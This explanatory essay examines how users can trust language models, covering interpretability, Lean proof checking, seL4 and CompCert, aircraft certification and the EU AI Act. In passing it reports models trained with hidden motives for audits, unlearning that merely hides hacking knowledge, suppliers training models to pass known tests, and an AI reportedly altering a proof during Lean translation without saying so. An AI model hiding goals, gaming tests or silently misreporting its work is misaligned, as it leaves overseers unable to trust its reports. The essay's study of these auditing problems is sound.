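Nordfors doesn't explain how he chose the neurons, so others can repeat the silencing but can't check the selection. His result may conflict with Cammarata's less than it seems to. If each pattern involves more than 40,000 neurons, most neurons must contribute to several patterns, but many of those contributions could be too weak for Cammarata to count as a neuron's main function.

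Even if researchers could understand every neuron perfectly, they might not understand the residual stream. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to store overlapping information (superposition) in the stream, because the need for compression is much greater there than in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, researchers may be able to label what a neuron adds to the stream without being able to list everything the stream already contains.

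The choice of texts matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another LessWrong post, welcomes Goodfire's work but points out that a theory should predict what happens in unfamiliar situations. It asks for tests on gibberish, on patterns the model can learn only from the prompt, and on messages written to get round a model's rules. This seems to me the most important objection for anyone who wants to use the results, because a description that researchers have checked on ordinary text may fail on the messages a dishonest customer would write.

 

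### Detecting, steering and auditing

Neurons can be useful even if their labels are incomplete. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons in open-weight models with tools that researchers have to train. They used either a Claude agent or a simple search to choose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model, which means changing its behaviour by altering its activations.

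The shop already has labelled claims, so a trained classifier would probably catch messages about lawyers better than a neuron would. A neuron is more useful when nobody has collected examples yet. Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions, which helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in the fine-tuned models.

They also examined "unlearning", which means training a model to forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about hacking. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A supplier that retrains the shop's model to ignore lawyers has a similar problem. The model may pass 300 new claims because the old tendency has gone, or because something now suppresses it in claims like those. The test results look the same either way, but inspection could help distinguish the two.

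Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so investigators have less to read.

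### Labels and source code

Researchers have long compared interpretability to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. A programmer who reads a line that refunds the list price can work out how much the program will refund on any order, because the programming language defines what the line does. She can also recompile recovered source code and check that it behaves like the original program.

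She would learn from the label "legal threats" roughly when one neuron fires. The decision depends on how strongly it fires, what hundreds of thousands of other neurons add, and what attention does with the result. The weights determine all of this exactly, but in practice she would have to run the model to work it out, which she could do by submitting the claim.

The LessWrong post about datasets suggests testing whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do better than they could from the prompt alone. The shop could give two employees the same 200 new claims and ask them to predict the model's decisions, with one also getting a list of the labelled neurons that fired. If the employee with the list predicted no better than the other, the labels would be of little use for this purpose, however accurate each one was. Tigges and colleagues predicted when single neurons would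 fire, and Arora and colleagues explained a choice between two forms of a verb, but both tasks are very different from predicting a refund decision.

Labels could still help with the repair. Suppose an engineer finds a neuron that fires whenever a customer mentions a lawyer, and the model stops paying worthless claims when she switches it off. She can then search for other messages that make it fire. If "my brother is a judge" does, she has found a new case to test without waiting for a customer to try it. If "I'll call a newspaper" doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the model will handle that threat correctly, because a different neuron may have the same effect. She would also have to check what else switching off the neuron changed.

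### Describing activations in words

Anthropic has also built a tool that describes activations in sentences, the one that picked up signs of Claude recognising tests. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how it works. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy learns to turn a list of activations into text, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, which the researchers measure by the share of the variation they recover:

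share recovered = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions leave out a good deal.

Nothing in the training directly rewards true descriptions. The researchers first train both copies on summaries of text and then penalise the describing copy for drifting too far from its starting point, which keeps its output readable. The describing copy still invents details. One description in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) mentions the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Anyone can spot that mistake by reading the text, but a false description of the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details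 are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens.

So an engineer who uses this tool relies on one opaque model to describe another. This need not be a problem if she treats the description as a lead and checks it by other means. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, so the researchers searched the training data and found questions that had been translated into English with their answers left in the original language. They could see this fault in the data itself, whether or not the descriptions were accurate.

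They also tested a description by changing it. When Claude had to complete a rhyme, the tool's description suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" and related words in the description to make it about "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, a programmer who changed a variable and got the expected result only half the time would think she had misunderstood the program.

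The tool's results in audits are similarly mixed. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive that led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors without access to the training data identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts with the tool, and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement, but the auditors still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The tool also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes.

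### Who can use these methods

The shop can't use any of these methods on a hosted model, because it receives only text and perhaps a few token probabilities. The supplier could inspect the model, but the shop would have to trust the supplier's account or that of an outside auditor with access to the weights. Findings from open-weight models also may not hold for suppliers' most advanced models, whose designs are secret. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, so size alone is unlikely to be an obstacle.

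If the shop ran an open-weight model on its own server, it could record the activations behind every disputed refund. Goodfire has published an atlas of neurons, and Anthropic has released versions of its describing tool for several open-weight models, so the staff could build on existing work. They would still need an engineer to run the experiments, and a new model would need new labels. A fine-tuned version of the same model might not need many, since Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses the neurons' existing functions.

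## Proving that a tool, or its output, is correct

The shop can't use tests or labelled neurons to work out how its model will treat every possible claim. In formal verification, people prove mathematically that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, including inputs nobody has tried, and a computer usually checks the proof. Researchers have done this for a small operating-system kernel and a C compiler, with a great deal of work. Nobody knows how to do it for a language model, but users may not need such a proof if they can check the model's output.

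### A kernel and a compiler

seL4 is a very small operating system kernel, the part of the system with full control of the hardware. It controls which memory each program may use and passes messages between programs, leaving files, networking and most device drivers to ordinary programs. Its developers wrote an abstract specification of every call that a program can make to the kernel, then proved that the C code always follows this specification. They wrote the proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a formal proof).

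The proof compares the state of the running C code with the state that the specification prescribes. The developers defined what it means for the two states to match, and proved that if they match before a call, they also match after it. So if they match when the kernel starts, they match after any number of calls, which means that the kernel never crashes and every call does what the specification prescribes. The seL4 project points out that tests alone couldn't establish this.

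The original seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and ran to 200,000 lines, about 27 for each line of C it covered. The whole project took about 25 person-years, of which roughly 12 went into the kernel's own proof and much of the rest into new tools and proof libraries.

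This first proof, described in *seL4*, assumes that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code are correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the binary code the processor runs correctly implements the C code. They also proved that the kernel enforces its access controls, so a program can't get at memory it has no permission to use. They still assume that the hardware is correct and that the specification describes what users need, since no proof can show that the developers specified the right thing.

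The natural specification for a compiler is that the translated program must behave as the original prescribes. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on the verified compiler CompCert, told ETAPS, a group of software conferences, that a first challenge was to define a realistic mathematical meaning for C. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy) presents a proof, written in the proof assistant Coq, that CompCert correctly translates a large subset of C into PowerPC instructions. The work then came to about 42,000 lines of Coq, of which about 14% were the compiler itself and about three-quarters were proof. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives later totals of 50,000 lines and four person-years. CompCert now accepts almost all of the 2011 version of C and produces code for four families of processors.

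The theorem guarantees that if CompCert accepts a program *p* and outputs a translation *t*, then *t* can do only what the definition of C allows *p* to do. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy this too, so users need experience to know that CompCert accepts the programs people write. The guarantee doesn't apply if *p* has undefined behaviour, and it doesn't cover how long the program takes, so it wouldn't prevent the timing leaks that worried Trail of Bits. Users also have to trust the hardware, the definitions of C and of the processor, and the unverified steps at either end of the compiler, which contained all the wrong-code bugs that Csmith found in CompCert.

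Hardly any everyday software has such a proof. Linux, Windows, PostgreSQL, GCC and LLVM all lack one. If Linux has 30 million lines and each took as much work to verify as a line of seL4, the whole would take 100,000 person-years. People who use these systems therefore rely on specifications, tests and repairs, so the lack of a correctness proof alone is not a fair objection to language models.

### Proofs and physical machines

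In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis doubted that proofs about programs would ever deserve much trust. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result, and find mistakes by doing so. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about ordinary programs, because the proofs would be very long and dull. They also expected the specification of a real system to be about as long and complicated as the system.

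They were right that nobody would read such proofs for pleasure. The proof of seL4 was too large for any member of the team to keep in their head. But Isabelle checks every step, so the proof doesn't depend on readers as a mathematician's does. People still have to read the specification, and much of the old objection still applies there.

*Program Verification: The Very Idea* (Fetzer, 1988) argues that a proof is about an abstract program, whereas users care about a physical machine, which can overheat, wear out or fail to match its manual. Only observation can show whether the machine fits the abstract description, so no proof can guarantee what it will do. In 2018, researchers disclosed a family of attacks called Spectre, in which one program works out another's secrets from tiny differences in how long the processor takes. The proofs for the operating-system kernel seL4 didn't rule out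 these attacks, because their description of the processor left out timing.

Fetzer's point is correct, and people who verify software now accept it when they list the hardware among their assumptions. It also applies to engines. The calculations behind the Trent 900 presumably covered the oil pipe as drawn, but the factory bored the pipe off centre. A proof that depends on assumptions is still useful because it leaves fewer places where something can go wrong. If a program on seL4 reads memory it shouldn't, the engineers can check the hardware and the other assumptions before they check the 7,500 lines of C.

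### What people can prove about neural networks

A trained network is a mathematical formula, so people can prove things about it too. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 small networks from a prototype system that advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. For most of the networks, they proved that no combination of distances and speeds in a given range makes the network report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Their software also found inputs that violated some other desired properties.

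The neurons in these networks are simpler than a language model's. Each takes a weighted sum of its inputs, outputs it if it is positive, and otherwise outputs 0. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification software avoids checking most of them separately by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers, but ranges lose information. Suppose *x* lies between 0 and 1 and two neurons output *x*. Their difference is always 0, but software that tracks only the range of each neuron will calculate that the difference lies between −1 and 1. Over many layers, such errors can grow until the final range is too wide to be useful.

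Newer tools can handle networks with millions of weights. They often prove that an image classifier will give a particular picture the same label if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. The proof doesn't show that the label is right, and it covers only that picture and nearly identical ones.

Language models are far larger than this, but the main obstacle to proving them correct is the lack of a formal specification, which even unlimited computing power would not supply. To prove that a model answers truthfully, someone would need a formula that separates true answers from false ones for every question a user might ask, which would amount to a formal description of the world. Helpfulness is no easier to specify, since the same answer may help a nurse and confuse a patient.

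Proving something about the software around the model is more realistic. Suppose the shop ran its model in a compartment of seL4 that contained only the current claim. Because of seL4's access-control proof, the model couldn't read another customer's address from the database, even if a message tricked it into trying, but it could still refuse a valid claim.

### Checking a proof, whatever produced it

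People can also check a model's answers without verifying the model itself. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given the answer 83 × 97 can check it in a minute without knowing how it was found.

Lean, a proof assistant, does something similar for mathematical proofs. A Lean proof is a formal text in which each step has to follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules. As Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026), every proof has to pass a small trusted program called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). The kernel rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules, whether a professor or a language model wrote it.

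On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. It can be stated in terms of two calculations on a square table of numbers. If the first row is *a*, *b* and the second is *c*, *d*, then

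determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger tables, both formulas have one product for every way of picking one number from each row and column. With 20 rows, that makes about 2.4 quintillion products. A standard shortcut finds the determinant in a few thousand steps, but it depends on the minus signs, and nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), by the theorist Lance Fortnow, explains that Anthropic's proof rules one out for methods that only add and multiply. For a table with *n* rows and some constant *c* above 0, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

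2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

Any fixed power of *n*, nᵏ, equals 2^(k log n). However large *k* is, c(log n)^(4/3) exceeds k log n once *n* is large enough, so the permanent needs more operations than any fixed power of *n*. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026).

Both proofs come with Lean versions. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's Lean version has about 73,000 lines, and that no human mathematician had checked the argument when the company released it. The lack of human checking matters less than it would for an ordinary paper, because the Lean check doesn't require anyone to understand the model that found the proof or trust the company that owns it. Aaronson considers this check well beyond what a journal would normally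 demand.

### What is left to trust

A kernel with a bug may accept a false proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *N* with 3*N* + 1, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid.

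de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the problem to a missing check in the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan used the same gap to write a short proof of a contradiction. This is as bad as a bug in a proof checker can be, because anything follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers posted a repair an hour after Gopinathan's report. Nanoda, a separately written checker, had also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed in a newer version.

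Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, saw little value in the second checker. He had never heard of an independent checker catching a false proof that a proof assistant had accepted, and he compared storing proofs for such a checker to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, weakens this objection. A search with an OpenAI model found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Still, two checkers offer less protection than they seem to if someone deliberately looks for a proof that fools both.

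Lean's developers have since gone further, as de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of the new kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked this proof, so the assurance is partly circular, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs. To guard against such bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same checking procedure. A false proof would now have to get past several very different programs. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

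Even a perfect checker cannot help someone who has proved the wrong theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version allows any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Nobody could prove it, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone required *n* to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no *n* would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

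Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the one in the paper. Of 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, Xena counted about 38 whose code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a hurried reader could easily assume so. Long definitions also make a formal statement hard to check. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. For VP ≠ VNP, Faisal reports that at the time of release, only AI readers had judged whether Anthropic's formal statement matched its paper.

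An AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had a much easier statement to check because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it long before. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers used two separate tools to confirm that the proof, released on 20 November, ended in exactly that statement. Several kernels then accepted the proof. It has 17 million lines, but Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that nanoda checked it in under 28 minutes.

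Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that a Lean proof may not show that the paper it accompanies is correct. An AI system that translates a flawed argument into Lean can change the argument until it passes, without reporting the change. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. The Lean proof, they say, doesn't correspond to the written one. This is a good reason to be careful when learning the argument from the paper, but it doesn't undermine a theorem stated faithfully in Lean, because the Lean proof is enough on its own.

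### Programs that come with proofs

Coding models can also write proofs about programs. Someone supplies a formal specification, the model writes a function and a proof that the function meets it, and a checker accepts or rejects the result. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 12,000 specifications. Models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, a language whose software fills in many proof steps automatically. The success rate was 44% in Verus, a system for verifying Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the figures don't measure the effect of language alone.

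Models did much worse when they had to write the specification too. In *Verina* (2025), by Ye, Yan and colleagues, the best model wrote a sound and complete specification for about half of 189 programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt at each proof, it completed fewer than one in twenty.

These results are more than a year old, and models have become much better at proofs since. Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof of consistency, though Breitner supervised it closely. The kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, with fewer instructions than the official kernel needs. Writing proofs, the slow and laborious part of verification, is therefore becoming much less work. The weak results on specifications are more worrying, because the check rejects a faulty proof but may not reveal a faulty specification.

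### A specification for refunds

Suppose the shop wants a proof for its refund function. Let *P* be the price the customer paid, *R* the total of earlier refunds on the order, *Q* the refund requested and *A* the amount the program pays, all in cents. Let *D* be the number of days since delivery. The shop's main worry is paying too much, so an employee might start with

R + A ≤ P

As long as the earlier refunds were within the limit, a program that never pays anybody meets this specification. The shop also has to specify when customers get their money:

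A = Q, if D ≤ 30 and R + Q ≤ P

A = 0, otherwise

Each input now has only one correct amount, and the first rule follows from the new ones. If the program pays *Q*, the condition guarantees that *R* + *Q* is at most *P*. If it pays nothing, the total stays at *R*, which was already at most *P*.

The proof would catch at least one mistake that a tester might miss. Suppose the model writes the function in Java with ordinary 32-bit integers, and a customer who has already had a refund of 1 cent requests another 2,147,483,647 cents. The sum *R* + *Q* overflows to a negative number, which is less than *P*, so the program pays out more than 21 million euros. Nobody could complete the proof without handling this case. One repair is to replace the check *R* + *Q* ≤ *P* with *Q* ≤ *P* − *R*, which is mathematically equivalent but can't overflow when *R* is between 0 and *P*.

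But the specification lacks a requirement that would prevent the couple's double refund. When their two requests arrive together, the program calls the function twice, both times with P = 10,000, R = 0 and Q = 8,000, and both calls return 80 euros, as specified. The proof is valid for the *R* that each call received, but that *R* is out of date by the time the second payment goes out.

To rule this out, the shop would have to specify the whole history of an order, not just a single call, and require that the refunds never add up to more than *P*, no matter how the requests overlap. A proof would have to assume that PostgreSQL's Serializable level works as its manual describes, which was not quite true for nine years. The employee would also have to think of simultaneous requests. She might learn of them by asking a model what the specification leaves out, but she would still have to judge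 its suggestions.

The 30-day rule could also be wrong. If a kettle breaks on day 40, the law may entitle the customer to a refund, but a program proven to follow the rule will still refuse it.

### Where checking costs as much as doing the work

Checking the refund function takes much less work than producing it. Once the shop has settled its specification, a computer can check a proof in seconds, so it matters little if the model's first ten attempts fail. Similarly, it may be hard to find a staff timetable that gives everybody the days off they asked for, but it is easy to check whether a given timetable does.

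By contrast, checking whether a language model was right to refuse a refund takes most of the work of deciding the claim, because an employee has to read the customer's message and weigh it against the shop's rules. She can check a sample, but if she checked every decision, the shop would save very little by using the model.

Advice can be even harder to check. Suppose the owner asks a model whether to open a second shop. She can check its arithmetic and look up its sources, but she would have to study rents and customers herself to find out whether the advice is good. Even the outcome won't prove whether it was, because good advice sometimes turns out badly and she will never see what would have happened if she had done the opposite.

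A scientist who asks which of ten experiments to run first has a similar problem. She could test the answer only by running several of them, which is the work she hoped to avoid. Even in mathematics, Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the theorem was worth proving.

Long tasks for agents often combine both kinds of work. Suppose an agent spends a day moving the shop's database to a new server. A short program can compare every record on the two machines and show that nothing went missing. It wouldn't detect that the agent had also left a password in a log file or switched off the nightly backup. The agent's commands are on record, but there may be thousands of them, and some do harm only in combination. The shop could have the agent stop after each stage so that an employee can review a few dozen commands at a time, but she would need to know enough about databases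 to recognise a bad command.

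## Suppliers, auditors and certifiers

A shop where nobody can recognise a bad database command can still rely on someone outside who can. Airline passengers haven't seen the engine's drawings, but they rely on a regulator that made the manufacturer show what the engine can survive. European law now gives some outsiders a right to look inside language models, but no regulator has set a standard that a model must pass. Someone who tampers with a model may also be able to hide the change, even from people who have the weights.

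### What an engine has to survive

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must issue a type certificate for a new engine design before airlines can use it. Part 33 of the aviation rules in the Code of Federal Regulations lists the tests. *§ 33.87* requires at least 150 hours of running, which for most engines means repeating a six-hour sequence 25 times. Engineers then take the engine apart and inspect it.

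The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 33.76 Bird ingestion* sets the number, weight and speed of the birds that a manufacturer must send into an aircraft engine during testing. For the largest engines, one test uses a single 3.65 kg bird at 200 knots (370 km/h), aimed at the most vulnerable exposed point of the front blades. The bird may wreck the engine, but it must not cause an uncontrolled fire or send debris through the casing. Another test uses three or four 1.15 kg birds within about a second. The engine must then run for another 20 minutes, roughly long enough to turn back and land, without permanently losing more than a quarter of its thrust.

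Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 33.94*, manufacturers also have to break off the most critical fan or compressor blade on purpose while the engine turns at its highest permitted speed. The engine must contain the damage without catching fire, and its mountings must hold for at least 15 seconds unless the damage stops the engine sooner.

This test doesn't cover a burst turbine disc, like the one on Qantas Flight 32, because no practical casing could stop the fragments. According to the rules, engineers can't sensibly estimate a failure rate for such a part, so the manufacturer has to control the disc's design, material, manufacture and service life closely enough to make a failure extremely unlikely.

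A type certificate covers a design, so the manufacturer must also test each engine it builds. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 21.128 Tests* requires at least five hours of running at the highest power the engine can sustain continuously. Once engines are in service, manufacturers must report certain failures, and the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires operators to inspect or repair a part. Regulators also check whether the tests find the right faults, and the FAA's *EHWG Final Report* (2017) compares failures in endurance tests with failures in service.

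Engine certification rules change slowly. In 2009, Canada geese disabled both engines of an airliner climbing out of New York, and the pilots landed on the Hudson River. The fan turns more slowly at climb power than at takeoff, so it throws less of a bird outwards and more of the bird enters the engine's core. The FAA added a test for this in 2023, in *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition*. The heaviest bird in the new test weighs 1.15 kg, about a third of the weight of a typical Canada goose. Certification therefore shows that an engine can survive the hazards on a published list, and people can argue about what the list should include.

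### Tracing every line of flight software

Aircraft software has its own standard, DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its requirements depend on how much harm a failure could do. Software whose failure could cause a crash is Level A and must meet 71 objectives. Someone other than the developer must check 30 of them.

Suppose a program has to warn the pilots if the aircraft is below 500 feet, the flaps are set for landing and the wheels are still up. The developers break this requirement down into more detailed ones, write code for each, and record which lines implement which requirement. They also write tests, taking the expected results from the requirements rather than the code. An auditor can trace a requirement to its code and tests, or trace a line of code back to its requirement. The developers have to justify or remove any line that has no requirement.

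At Level A, the tests also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For the wheel warning, four tests are enough. In the first, all three conditions hold and the warning sounds. In each of the other three, a different condition is false and the warning stays off. In general, *n* conditions need at least *n* + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, the minimum is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

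DO-178C gives auditors evidence that developers worked carefully and that the code does what the requirements specify, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. That evidence is of little help if the requirements are wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS could push the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. It worked as specified, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Certifiers can also miss a good deal if they depend on the supplier to tell them what matters. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

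A trained neural network fits DO-178C badly. Its code is mostly a few routines for multiplying and adding, and nearly every line runs when the network processes a single picture. Developers could therefore reach nearly full code coverage with one test and learn almost nothing about how the network behaves. That behaviour depends on the network's weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. There is also no obvious way to break a requirement such as "find the runway in the picture" into smaller ones that a programmer could implement.

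In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes a different kind of evidence, called learning assurance. Engineers would do much of the tracing on the training data instead of the code. For a camera system that finds runways, they would first define the conditions in which pilots may use it, such as a range of heights, approach angles and visibility. They would then show that the training pictures cover this range and have correct labels, and test the network on pictures that its trainers never saw. In flight, a monitor would warn the crew when conditions fall outside the range. EASA formally proposed rules along these lines in November 2025.

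This looks like a sensible way to certify a runway detector, because engineers can describe its working conditions with a few measurements. The shop would have trouble describing customers' messages that way. It could restrict the model to English refund claims under 300 words, but a message that tries to trick the model can meet these limits.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on suppliers of language models and lets the European Commission check on those suppliers, but European law doesn't require them to get a certificate before they release a model. *Article 53* of the Act applies to all suppliers of general-purpose models, which include large language models. They have to keep technical documentation for regulators, explain the model's capabilities and limits to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

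Suppliers can protect their trade secrets when they give those firms information. Suppliers of free, open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model is advanced enough to pose a "systemic risk" under the Act, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. If the shop downloads a small open-weight model, it may therefore get all the weights but less explanation than a customer of a hosted model would.

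Suppliers of the most advanced models also have to assess and reduce systemic risks. Most of them have signed a code of practice, which requires a report on the model's safety and security before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must also have independent evaluators assess the model, unless they can show it is as safe as one already assessed or can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what adequate access for these evaluators might include, such as the model's activations and a version with as few safety measures as possible. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time.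 It adds that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

The European Commission itself can demand much more. Its AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request a model's source code and weights, access to the servers that run it, and the ability to change the model's internal state during a test. This access can be as extensive as that of the supplier's own employees. The Commission can also make the supplier switch off logging, so that the supplier can't see which tests the evaluators run. This is useful because a supplier that knew the tests could train the model to pass them.

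So far the European Commission has relied mainly on questions. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical discussions with suppliers its "first tool of choice". It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or have a model withdrawn. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases".

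By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that urges the EU to follow up such requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The letter objects that the most demanding duties still rest on suppliers' own declarations, and it calls for the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

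| | Aircraft engine in the US | Most advanced language models in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The FAA has to issue a certificate | The supplier assesses the risks and, under the code, submits a report |
| Standard to meet | Published tests with fixed limits | Broad duties, with limits that suppliers largely set themselves |
| After a failure | The FAA can order inspections and repairs | The Commission can demand information, access, changes or withdrawal |

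The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission. A regulator can require a test with a 3.65 kg bird because engineers know how birds damage engines. No known short list of tests would show that a language model is safe for everything people use it for. A regulator could write tests for one use, and the Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. However, the EU has postponed those rules until 2 December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that other laws regulate, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

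### What suppliers publish

The shop has none of the Commission's powers, so it depends on the information suppliers provide. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in a middle group that averaged 36.

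Some of the questions matter a good deal to a firm like the shop, such as whether the company publishes a log of model changes and whether it discloses that it serves a quantized version. Others concern the quality of the evidence. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a customer can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

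The average had fallen from 58 in 2024, partly because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed many of the questions and made several harder to satisfy. But there were also signs that companies had become less open. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before, and some had stopped publishing facts they used to disclose.

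Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else. Anyone can download DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, but the companies scored 32 and 26 for disclosure. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others got no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and design. The scores don't measure how reliable the models are.

### Why auditors want to see inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that auditors who can only send prompts and read answers will miss too much. It recommends also giving them access to the model's weights, activations and gradients (measures of how a small change in one number would affect the output), and to information about how the supplier made the model, such as training data, code and internal test results.

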